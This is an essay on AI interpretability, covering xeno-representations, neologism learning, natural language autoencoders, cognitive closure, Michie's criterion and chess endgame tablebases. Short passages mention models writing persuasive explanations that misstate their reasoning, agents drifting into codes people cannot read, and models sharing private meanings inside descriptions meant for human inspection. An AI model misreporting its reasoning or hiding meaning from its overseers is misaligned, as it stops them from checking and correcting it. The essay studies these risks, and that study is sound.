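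Failing to explain a model doesn't show that it has concepts people lack. Kim describes a family of methods meant to highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier's decision. In 2018 she and her colleagues found that the highlights hardly changed when they replaced the classifier's parameters with random numbers. She blames this on researchers acting as if M and H were the same. But the result may equally show that the methods were poor, since a classifier with random parameters has no concepts for them to miss.

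### Locating a representation without saying what it means

Pierucci and colleagues consider the possibility that some concepts have no adequate human counterpart. They define M as the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H as the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. The rest of M is X, and its members are xeno-representations. This H is smaller than Kim's because it leaves out human concepts that the model lacks.

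Pierucci and colleagues present xeno-representations as more than ideas that people hadn't thought of, but their definition requires only that no available human concept describes them "adequately". They also hope that people will eventually understand some xeno-representations. On that reading, a distinction that nobody has explained counts as a xeno-representation until somebody explains it. In one of their invented examples, distant words in a text are more likely to share a certain letter. They say that people could describe this pattern completely, so by their own definition it seems to belong in H.

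The more useful part of the paper separates identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can find it repeatedly, measure it and change it with predictable effects, and they have interpreted it when they can say what distinction it represents. In other sciences, identification has also come before interpretation. Geneticists mapped the positions of genes on fruit fly chromosomes decades before anyone knew what genes were made of.

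Pierucci and colleagues propose a search that leaves meaning until last:

1. Look for a structure in the model's activity that recurs across many prompts, without deciding beforehand what it should mean.
2. Strengthen, suppress or replace it and measure some definite outcome. Compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, since almost any large disturbance will alter what a model does.
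3. Repeat the test on new data with a fixed procedure. Someone who tries thousands of structures and outcomes will find striking coincidences.
4. Map its geometry, including which other representations lie close to it and which changes to the input leave it alone.
5. Try to put its meaning into words. It is a candidate if the earlier measurements stay stable while the verbal accounts are weak or keep changing.

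The outcome in step 2 can be strange, as long as it is measurable. Their example is the chance that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter *a*. To weigh the evidence, they suggest a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if this structure has an effect of its own, divided by the probability of the data if it has none. A Bayes factor of 20 means the data are 20 times as likely if the structure has such an effect as if it doesn't.

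Steps 1 to 4 would be worth doing even if no xeno-representations exist. Step 5 is the weak point because it can't distinguish a concept that is beyond people from one that nobody has worked out yet. Verbal accounts also keep changing when a structure mixes several ordinary concepts, or when the person or model writing them isn't very good. Any of these causes would make labels for GPT-2's many unexplained neurons unstable. The search is still only a proposal, and all the xeno-representations the paper describes are hypothetical.

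The paper asks why interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts if so many others are possible, and compares this to Fermi's question about why nobody has met any aliens. It answers that researchers mostly look for concepts they can already name; a probe for king safety, for example, can't find anything else. This is a good reason not to treat the familiar findings as a fair sample of what models contain, but it gives no evidence about what else they contain.

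### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. Take the activity at one layer of a network:

1. A property is any way of sorting the possible states of that layer into "yes" and "no". Each property is therefore a set of states.
2. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether English, mathematics or computer code. Anyone could in principle list all such strings, shortest first, so there are only as many descriptions as there are whole numbers.
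3. If the numbers in the layer can vary continuously, there are infinitely many states. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can then contain every set of states.
4. Some properties therefore have no description.

In Cantor's argument, we take any list of properties P₁, P₂, P₃, … and choose a different state for each one, *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃, …. We then build a new property that contains *z*₁ exactly when P₁ does not, *z*₂ exactly when P₂ does not, and so on. This property differs from every property on the list on at least one state, so it can't be on the list.

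The mathematics is correct, but it also applies to a mercury thermometer. The height of the mercury varies continuously, so there are more sets of heights than descriptions, but this does not show that thermometers contain meanings people cannot understand. Human brains would also have indescribable properties if their states vary continuously.

Computers store each number with limited precision, so real networks don't vary continuously, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. A layer with N possible states has 2^N properties, and someone could describe any of them by writing "yes" or "no" for each state. A toy layer of 10 on-off switches has 1,024 states, so 1,024 answers describe any property, and these fit in about 205 characters of a 32-symbol alphabet. A layer of 4,000 numbers with 16 binary digits each has up to 2^64,000 states, and nobody could write that many answers. In a real network,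 the remaining gap is therefore between short descriptions and impossibly long ones.

That gap concerns properties in general, and almost all of them are collections of states with no pattern, which would be of no use to any network. The distinctions a trained network computes all have finite descriptions of a size that a computer can manage, because the network is itself a finite file. The file and a rule such as "the activity along this direction is above 0.3" together specify a distinction exactly. But a description in this sense can be code that nobody can follow, so a distinction can be describable without being understandable.

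Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which distinctions trained models use, so the counting argument gives their case very little support. It would have to compare the number of distinctions a model uses with the number of concepts people can learn, and nobody knows how to count either.

### Where alien concepts are likely

Training gives a better reason to expect concepts that people do not have. Language models learn mostly from human writing, which pushes them toward human categories, but some training removes this pressure. Lee, Cho and Kiela, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, took AI agents that had learned to communicate in human language and rewarded them only for succeeding at a shared task. The agents could still use each other's messages, but the messages drifted away from ordinary language. In experiments by Kottur and colleagues, agents invented codes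 that gave nearly perfect results but that people could hardly interpret. An unreadable code can still refer to ordinary things, but if models train mainly by cooperating with other models, the reward does not favour concepts that people share.

Whether a model's concepts differ from people's probably also depends on the subject. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential risk site, predicts little trouble with concepts for things people perceive, such as dogs, chairs and colours. The features people already use to pick out dogs may be the best ones, in which case a stronger model could not improve on them. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change. Physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times since ancient Greece, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed, and a model that surpasses physicists would probably replace some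 more. The essay also predicts new concepts for special purposes. Nobody would have the concept of a pawn without the game of chess, and a model may invent many such concepts for activities that people have never thought about.

This division is plausible, but new theoretical concepts are also the kind people have the most practice learning. In the essay's example, a modern physicist arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and can't explain how they work. He would struggle to explain a transistor in an afternoon, but he might do well if he had students and several decades, and people did eventually reach the same concepts without his help.

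Models can also take in signals that people perceive poorly or not at all. Pierucci and colleagues mention networks that learn from electronic noses, which are rows of gas sensors that respond to a chemical over time. Another network arranges smells in a space that predicts how distantly related animals respond to them, both in their brains and in their behaviour. Many languages have few words for smells, so parts of such a space may have no name. People could still learn some of them by sniffing samples, as wine tasters do. A pattern across gas sensors that doesn't correspond to any smell would be harder to teach, though a chemist might recognise it on a graph.

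### Inventing words for a model's concepts

People can have a concept without having a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, for example, but English speakers can also see the difference. A word makes a concept easier to use, though, and Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines need new words, or neologisms, for each other's concepts. They recommend a new word even where people already have one. OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation rose for positive text, and calling it "sentiment" invites readers to assume that the network's concept is the same as theirs.

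Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing language may be able to describe any machine concept at length, but they argue that long descriptions are inconvenient. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but would find it tiresome, and couldn't build "houseboat" or "courthouse" from the description. If Hewitt and colleagues are right, people can still use a concept they have no word for, but it is harder to use.

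The method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers put the new word into prompts, show the model answers that fit the intended concept alongside answers that don't, and adjust the word's embedding until the model favours the answers that fit. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

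One test measured how often the model Gemma would guess a hidden number between 1 and 9. Random guessing finds the number within 10 tries 69 percent of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it would find the number within 100 tries only about 20 percent of the time. The researchers then used a new word to teach Gemma the human concept "diverse", which greatly increased the variety of its guesses.

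In the opposite direction, Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, the scores averaged 3.8, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were extremely not "good". The second group included refusals, which Gemma often scored lowest. People can learn something from this about how Gemma scores answers, but the idea that a refusal is a bad answer is hardly new to them.

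In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments to test whether a model can explain a word it has learned this way. They trained words for seven simple concepts, each on 700 questions with three sample answers per question. They then asked Gemma twelve questions about what each new word meant, and a stronger model, Gemini, condensed the replies into one instruction. To check the explanation, they replaced the new word with that instruction and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way as they had with the word. They also tried single words that Gemma offered as synonyms.

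The table shows how much of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each version reproduced. A figure above 100 means the version went further than the examples.

| Concept | New word | Gemma's long explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
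| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average the explanations did almost as well as the words. The exception was "use the word *like* a lot." Gemma followed it perfectly when prompted with the new word, but the explanation reproduced only 32 percent of the effect. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even this came from Gemini noticing how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies. A structure can therefore have a stable effect while verbal accounts of it fail, even when its meaning can be stated in six words. Such a structure would look like a promising xeno-representation by the criteria of Pierucci and colleagues.

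When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word for one-sentence answers, one odd suggestion was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, even though Gemini hadn't learned the new word. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means brevity to both models but not to people. People already have the concept of brevity, so only this use of the word is alien to them.

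The hardest concept tested was an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. No one has a good description of what makes Gemini assign an answer a high probability. Gemma produced such answers 28 percent of the time when shown five examples, and a new word raised this to 67 percent. So a word can pass a concept from one model to another when people have only a rough idea of what the concept covers. But the experiments measured how words affect models, and a person who learned Gemma's new word might still be unable to tell which answers it applies to.

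### How much of a model's activity fits into words

Another approach is to translate the activity into English and measure how much is lost. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, does this with two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activity at a single point in a text and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original activity from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

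The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

Suppose the activity is a single number, with values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four texts. Guessing the mean, 5, every time gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. If the reconstructor predicts 4, 5, 5 and 8, its squared errors are 4, 1, 1 and 0, which average 1.5. The score is 1 − 1.5/5, or 0.7.

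Before the main training, the researchers taught both copies using another model's summaries of the preceding text. That alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to 0.6 to 0.8. A description in ordinary words can therefore preserve well over half of the variation in the activity, at least for the one middle-to-late layer studied in each model.

The remaining 20 to 40 percent may still be expressible. Scores were still rising slowly with more training, and a few paragraphs can't hold every detail of several thousand numbers. Some of the gap may also come from the reconstructor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that it starts from the model's state after reading a description, not the state the original text produced. Variance also gives large movements in the activity more weight than small ones, regardless of how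 much they matter to the model's behaviour.

The successful part also needs some caution, because nothing in the reward requires the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep them readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising large changes in wording. But both copies come from the same model, and the "lack" experiments show that models can share meanings that people would never guess. Someone could test for such a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, since a paraphrase should preserve only the ordinary meaning.

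The descriptions also contain false details. The general theme is usually right, but for a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text doesn't mention. The researchers tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description at that point mentioned rabbits, habits and carrots. They changed these to mice, houses and cheese, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's state. When they made this change strong enough, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

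Descriptions can also bring out knowledge that a model doesn't report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with attributes such as the native language of people who had written essays in English. Researchers asked the small model Qwen3-8B for each attribute in 32 phrasings. With almost every phrasing, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activity at 4 to 8 points in the text than from the text itself. The facts it had failed to report were ordinary ones, such as "the writer's first language is Japanese". Some of what looks hidden in M is therefore already in H, and people only need a better way to elicit it.

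A different measurement asks which parts of the activity a model is ready to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the lens finds the direction of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages it over a thousand prompts:

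J = average of (change in the final layer's activity) / (change in this layer's activity)

The average shows what a piece of activity generally inclines the model to say, rather than its effect in a single sentence. Multiplying a layer's activity by J and then applying the model's usual conversion from activity to tokens gives a ranked list of words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

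They use the name "J-space" for the activity that can be written as a combination of a few of these directions. Most of the features that the model represents lie outside it, and the company Apolo, in a summary of the paper, puts its share of the variance at just a few percent. However, Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning.

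The figures of a few percent and 60 to 80 percent measure different things, because a natural language autoencoder can use whole paragraphs, while the J-space allows only a handful of single tokens at a time. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activity has dimensions, so a mixture of enough token directions could probably reproduce any activity. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on the number of tokens is somewhat arbitrary. The lens also misses concepts that take several tokens to name, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to capture with a separate method.

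Activity outside the J-space may also be understandable to people. For example, language models keep track of a word's part of speech and the number of characters in a line, and people have concepts for both. Most people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, but linguists can work out the rules by studying how people speak. Similarly, activity that a model can't report may be just as accessible to a researcher studying the model from outside. So neither figure measures how much of M lies in H.

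### Whether anything is beyond people in principle

Experiments can show that people haven't understood something yet, but not that they never could. Several thinkers have argued about whether there are things people could never understand, and their arguments lead to quite different conclusions about whether some of a model's concepts are beyond people.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never produce a concept of that property. Monkeys can grasp ideas that rats cannot, but they cannot grasp the idea of an electron. Human minds also evolved, so it would be surprising if they had no such limits. McGinn thinks we are closed to the property that links the brain to consciousness. Introspection shows us consciousness but not the brain, and examining a brain never shows us consciousness,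 so neither gives us a concept that covers the link. He adds that our inability to grasp a property is no reason to think it unreal or supernatural.

For interpretability, this would mean that a model could form concepts in ways that people can't, and so grasp properties that are closed to us. The best reply is Daniel Dennett's. A monkey doesn't find electrons baffling, because it can't understand a question about them. People can ask the questions that McGinn says they can't answer, which makes the comparison with monkeys much weaker. The reply is especially good for neural networks, because a researcher can point to a direction in a model's activity, record when activity along it rises, and ask what it tracks. But understanding a question doesn't guarantee the ability to understand its answer, so Dennett's reply removes McGinn's best evidence for closure without showing that people have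 no limits.

The physicist David Deutsch holds the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that can be explained. He reasons that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. People can follow any program step by step, and can add to their memory with paper and machines. If physical systems understand things by computing, he concludes, another mind could be faster or remember more, but it could not understand anything that people in principle could not.

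But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Processing one token with Qwen3-8B takes roughly one multiplication for each of its 8 billion parameters. A clerk doing one multiplication per second without sleep would take about 250 years and still not know what the text was about. John Searle made a similar point with his Chinese room, in which a man who understands no Chinese produces sensible replies by following rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Deutsch would answer that people create explanations rather than just following steps. But he would then have to show that the ability to create explanations is universal, in addition to relying on the universality of computers.

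Deutsch's claim also covers only what can be explained. Suppose a model predicts a disease by adding up 10,000 weak clues with no common cause. There may be no explanation of its success shorter than the list of clues. Deutsch could accept this, since no other being would understand the list more deeply than people do. If he is right, no concept is beyond people in principle, but learning one could still take longer than a lifetime, which is too long for a doctor or an auditor who needs to use it.

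Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of an utterly alien set of concepts makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argues that we can interpret a creature's speech only by assuming that it is mostly right, by our standards, about the things around it. Otherwise we can't match its words to anything. If we couldn't translate any of its noises, we would have no grounds for calling them a language. Partial differences in concepts are also hard to identify. If a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl", which is a similar boat, he may have misjudged the position of the mast or he may use the word differently. We can only decide which by assuming that he agrees with us about most other things.

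The same problem comes up with models. If a "dog" direction also activates for wolves, the model may have a broader concept than ours, or it may have our concept and mistake wolves for dogs. Davidson's argument also raises a problem for the definition of a xeno-representation, which Pierucci and colleagues say must track some regularity across contexts. To show that a representation does this, researchers need some way to say what the regularity is, and if they can, they have at least begun to interpret the representation. If they can't, they may have found a mechanism that affects the output without representing anything.

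Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) gives the strongest objection to Davidson's argument. Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They can talk to us about most things, but they can't understand general relativity. If the rest of us didn't exist, a philosopher among them could use Davidson's argument to conclude that no concepts lie beyond theirs, and he would be wrong. We may be in the same position relative to some other mind.

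Nagel's case allows for concepts that people can't understand, but both sides still share a great many others. Language models seem unlikely to differ from people more than this, because they learned from human writing and answer in it. People who can't understand such a concept could still learn when it is active, which familiar concepts lie near it, and what happens when they suppress it. Similarly, the permanent nine-year-olds could learn that a navigation system goes wrong when somebody removes the correction for relativity. They could then insist that nobody remove it, even though they could never work it out themselves.

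## Knowledge that people can understand but cannot use

A superhuman model whose concepts are all familiar could still be of little use to people, because its knowledge might consist of too many small pieces for them to combine, or might take them too long to apply.

### Four hundred weak cues

As an illustration, imagine a doctor who has to decide which of her patients have a certain disease. Half of them do. There are 401 signs she could look at, such as poor sleep or a slightly raised temperature, and each one points to the right answer 55 percent of the time. The signs go wrong independently of each other. The doctor has time for five signs per patient and goes with the majority, so she is right whenever at least three of the five are right:

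10 × 0.55³ × 0.45² + 5 × 0.55⁴ × 0.45 + 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.34 + 0.21 + 0.05 ≈ 0.59

A model does the same with all 401 signs. On average about 220 of them point the right way, with a standard deviation of about 10, and the model needs 201 to be right. That margin of about two standard deviations makes it right about 98 percent of the time. It would be right about 69 percent of the time with 25 signs and about 84 percent with 101.

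The doctor understands this model completely. She knows what every sign means, and she could learn the method from one sentence. But she can't do the sum for each patient, because at ten seconds per sign it would take her 67 minutes. If she had the time and a pencil, she would do nearly as well as the model. Even if she misread one sign in twenty, she would be right about 96 percent of the time.

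The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. Real signs are often wrong in the same cases, so the model gains less from counting more of them. If one sign were right 90 percent of the time, the doctor could get most of the benefit from that sign alone. So when researchers find a model that weighs hundreds of cues, they should check how well the best five would do before concluding that people can't use the model's knowledge.

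In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) include this kind of limit in their definition of an interpretable model. The model's concepts must mean what the person takes them to mean, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways the person can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement even if every condition is clear. They also argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models, and they report interpretable language models that match ordinary ones. But design can't explain the trade-off in every task. In the doctor's case, no redesign would help, because no rule that uses only five of the signs can be right more than 59 percent of the time.

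### Michie's criterion

Donald Michie, an early machine-learning researcher, proposed a way to test whether a machine's knowledge is of use to people. His 1988 paper set out three criteria for a learning system:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also puts what it has learned into symbolic form, such as written rules.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than she would have by studying the data alone.

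*Learning to Play* (2026) places most modern machine learning in the weak category, including AlphaGo.

Michie's ultra-strong criterion is demanding because it compares the machine's explanation with studying the data. Suppose a student who scores 50 on a test would score 57 after an hour with the explanation and 60 after an hour with the raw examples. The explanation gives her usable knowledge, since her score improves, but the machine fails the criterion because she would have learned more from the examples alone.

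*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends this test for AI systems that make discoveries, because language models can write persuasive explanations that don't reflect how they reached their conclusions. Measuring people's performance exposes explanations that are persuasive but useless, but it doesn't detect when a helpful explanation is false about the machine. A person might improve by learning a good rule that the machine doesn't use, which is fine for a learner but not for someone who wants to check the machine.

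### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, report the first experimental demonstration of Michie's criterion. Their system, Metagol, uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of facts and examples. The researchers gave cognitive science students an invented chemistry problem, with facts about how substances were related and a few examples of pairs that were or weren't "exothermic". The problem was a disguised family tree, in which two substances were exothermic if a third connected them, as a parent connects a grandparent to a grandchild.

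Of the 43 students, 22 first tried to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote something down, and one got it right. Leaving that student out, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. The researchers then showed them Metagol's rules, and their average on a second, equivalent test rose to 5.24. The other 21 students saw the rules without trying the problem first and averaged 4.33. Practice might explain part of the first group's improvement, but the second group scored far above 1.76 with no practice on the chemistry problem.

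All of these students had already studied Prolog, the programming language used for Metagol's rules, so people without that background might have gained less. The task also favoured explanation, because the rule was hard to find but short, easy to apply and based on a concept that everyone has. The doctor's rule, by contrast, is easy to find but takes an hour to apply.

### The cognitive window

Explanations can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a board game called the Island Game. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game is noughts and crosses with the board rearranged so that people don't recognise it.

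A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned these into text and pictures. The rules used the idea of a pair, which is two of the three territories needed for a win while the third is still free:

- To win in one move, take the territory that completes a set of three.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
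- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Your opponent has to block it, and you then need to be able to make the two-pair move above.

The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online who had middling scores at the start. Everyone answered 15 test questions, trained on nine more positions for which they saw the right answers, and then answered another 15 questions. Half of them also saw the explanations during training. Afterwards, this half did better than the others on two-move wins (p = 0.028) but no better on one-move wins. The explanations made them worse on three-move wins (p = 0.005).

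The researchers asked a separate group of 30 people to explain some of their own moves, mostly ones they had got wrong or hesitated over. In the two-move positions, the half who had seen the explanations had chosen correctly on 51 percent of these moves, compared with 42 percent for the half who hadn't. In the three-move positions, the figures were 48 and 52 percent. Nobody gave a good description of how to win in three moves.

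Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", a pair of conditions that an explanation has to meet in order to help:

1. The rule must be simple enough to learn. If it isn't, people pick up only part of it and do worse than if they had never seen it.
2. Applying the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem without it. If it doesn't, the explanation brings no benefit.

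The one-move rule fails the second condition because following it means looking for a winning move, which people already do. The two-move rule meets both conditions because it is short and counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply. The three-move rule is too complicated to learn from a brief explanation.

To measure how hard a rule is to learn, they assume that people search through all the rules of a given length until they find one that fits. The number of possible rules is

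*B* = *mⁿ* × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*)

where *n* is the number of lines in the rule, *m* the number of templates a line can follow, *p* the number of basic concepts, and *j* the most conditions a line can have. For the Island Game, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2. That gives 1,024 possible rules with two lines, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. From people's written descriptions, the researchers estimated that the online participants could handle two lines and a small group of university students four. The two-move rule has two lines and the three-move rule has seven.

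These limits came from the same experiments they are meant to explain, so the close fit isn't strong evidence for them. The harmful effect also comes from a single sample. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The researchers attribute this partly to adults already knowing the game and partly to the explanations overwhelming younger pupils. The general idea of a window is more convincing than the numbers. If it is right, learning only part of a model's rule can leave a person worse off than learning none of it.

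A newer experiment suggests that it is difficult to judge whether an explanation fits the window without trying it on people. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the possible faults evenly. With eight possible faults, a four-four split gives one bit of information, while a one-seven split gives about half a bit. Forty people learned from examples alone, 62 also read explanations that language models had written from machine-learned rules, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly, either on circuits or on two related puzzles.

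AI judges had nevertheless rated the language models' explanations above hand-written ones that had successfully taught people in earlier experiments. When the researchers looked only at the 56 people who did best on their first question, the short expert explanations helped with circuits, but the longer AI-written ones didn't. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The explanations came from models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer systems may write better ones. But the study gives a good reason to measure what people learn instead of asking a model which explanation is best.

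### Perfect play in chess endgames

Endgame tablebases are a much harder case. A tablebase covers every chess position with a small number of pieces and gives the result if both sides play perfectly, usually with some measure of how many moves the win takes. Programmers build one by working backwards, marking every position in which Black is checkmated, then every position in which White can give checkmate on the next move, then every position in which Black can't avoid reaching one of those, and so on. Any position that this method never marks as a win for either side is a draw.

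Anyone who knows the rules of chess can understand the procedure and every entry it produces, but there are far too many entries for a person to take in. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, there are 423,836,835,667,331 positions with seven pieces, and the files take up 18.4 terabytes. That is about 0.35 bits per position, less than one yes-or-no answer each, so the compression must exploit a great deal of regularity. At a million characters per book, the compressed files would still fill about 18 million books. Working out the entries by hand at one per second would take over 13 million years.

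The rules of chess plus the instruction to work backwards from checkmate are a short description of perfect endgame play, but a player can't carry out that instruction at the board. She needs a rule that is both short and quick to apply, and researchers have had trouble finding such rules. Early programs learned decision trees that predicted how many moves a win would take, but the trees were so complicated that chess experts struggled to follow them. Another early program kept its rules to about seven lines to suit human short-term memory, but it learned perfect play only for positions within a move or two of the end.

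Some tablebase wins take more than 500 moves, but even a grandmaster can fail to play much shorter ones. A queen beats a rook in almost every position, and with perfect play it takes at most 31 moves to win the rook or give checkmate. In 1977 the grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against a computer that defended with a tablebase, and he failed to win within 50 moves. He studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. Browne had learned something useful, but he was still far from perfect play.

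Other lessons from tablebases are easy to remember. Players used to think a knight could draw against two bishops if the defender reached a certain setup. A tablebase showed in 1983 that the bishops generally win, ignoring the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. A player can learn this in a few seconds, but it doesn't tell her how to win. Even if she could play the longest wins, the 50-move rule would make many of them useless in a tournament.

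John Nunn, an English grandmaster and mathematician, has done more than almost anyone to turn tablebases into advice. His *Secrets of Rook Endings* (1992) covers a single ending, rook and pawn against rook. The marks Haworth and Regan use in *Key for EGTB Analysis*, which draw on Nunn, give some idea of how such work reduces the material. One marks a move that is the only way to win. Others mark different kinds of zugzwang, positions in which a player would rather not have to move. These marks show where a player's choice matters. If six moves all win, she can play any of them without knowing which is fastest. A player can therefore ignore most of a tablebase and still win, provided she knows the critical positions.

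But there are many critical positions, and they often break the rules of thumb that players rely on. Nunn (2013) used the seven-piece tablebases to check positions with two pawns against one in a classic book on rook endings by Levenfish and Smyslov. He found subtleties that even expert players had missed, and counter-intuitive ideas were relatively common. Each of these can go into a book once someone finds it, but a player has to remember them all and recognise during a game which one applies.

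Tablebases probably make the problem look worse than it is for trained models. A tablebase has an entry for every position, so it doesn't need to generalise. A neural network can't store hundreds of trillions of entries and has to rely on patterns to play well. People may be able to learn some of those patterns, as they have learned some of AlphaZero's.

### Teams of people and engines

People might not need to absorb all of a machine's knowledge if they could work with it and contribute something of their own. This worked in chess for a while. After Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he came to think that people and engines together played the most impressive chess. Asimov Press recounts a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. Teams like theirs became known as centaurs.

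The same essay claims that a human partner added nothing after AlphaZero arrived in 2017. It gives no match results to support this, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose a person notices and corrects half of an engine's mistakes, but also replaces 2 percent of its good moves with worse ones. If a weak engine makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 moves, the person fixes 50 and spoils 18 good moves, so the team plays better than the engine alone. If a stronger engine makes one mistake in 1,000 moves, the same person, with the same skill, fixes half a mistake on average and spoils about 20 good moves. In practice, a stronger engine's mistakes would probably also be harder to notice, which would make the human partner even less useful.

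Better explanations would help such a team only if they let the person tell the engine's rare mistakes from its many good moves that look strange. Otherwise she does best not to override the engine. She can still learn a lot from it, even if she has nothing to add to its play. Asimov Press also reports that top grandmasters are now stronger than any earlier generation, because they study with engines.

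Chess is an unfavourable case for the human partner because its aim is fixed and the engine has full information about the position. An executive who works with a model might have information that the model lacks, such as what a customer said in private. She could then improve its decisions even if she were no better than the model at any task for which they both had the information.

### Which limits better explanations can ease

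Memory is the limit that a good teacher can do most about, for example by naming a concept that keeps coming up. Without the word "parent", a definition of "great-grandparent" has to list eight cases, from a father's father's father to a mother's mother's mother. With it, the definition takes three lines, including two to say that a parent is a father or a mother. Muggleton and colleagues tested this with 78 students and found less benefit than they expected. The extra concept appeared to help only with great-grandparents, and only when the students had no familiar names to go by and were not prompted to think about what the rule meant. Even then, the effect was not quite statistically significant. Students who could correctly name what a rule described did better on questions about it, but they may simply have understood it better already.

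The order of teaching also matters. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight efficiently by merging small sorted groups into larger ones. People who learned merging before sorting did better than those who learned sorting first. A rule too big to learn all at once may therefore be learnable in parts. The three-move rule in the Island Game might be one such rule, since it contains the two-move rule.

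Explanations help less with speed. They can make a person faster if they contain a shortcut, as counting pairs did in the Island Game, and practice can make her faster at a method she already knows. But if the doctor has to look at 401 signs, explaining each one more clearly won't reduce the number. She needs more time or a computer to do the adding. Hubinger's proposal that people use what they learn to build another, safer system would suit her well, since a simple spreadsheet could apply the rule and she could check every line.

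How much it helps to learn a rule's exceptions depends on how common each one is. A rule of thumb might give the right move in 90 percent of positions, with 1,000 exceptions making up the rest. If ten of them account for half of the failures, a player who learns those ten will be right 95 percent of the time. If all the exceptions are equally common, learning ten brings her only to 90.1 percent. A good explanation can rank the exceptions and describe the sort of position in which the rule tends to fail, so that she at least knows when to be careful, but a thousand rare exceptions still won't be worth memorising.

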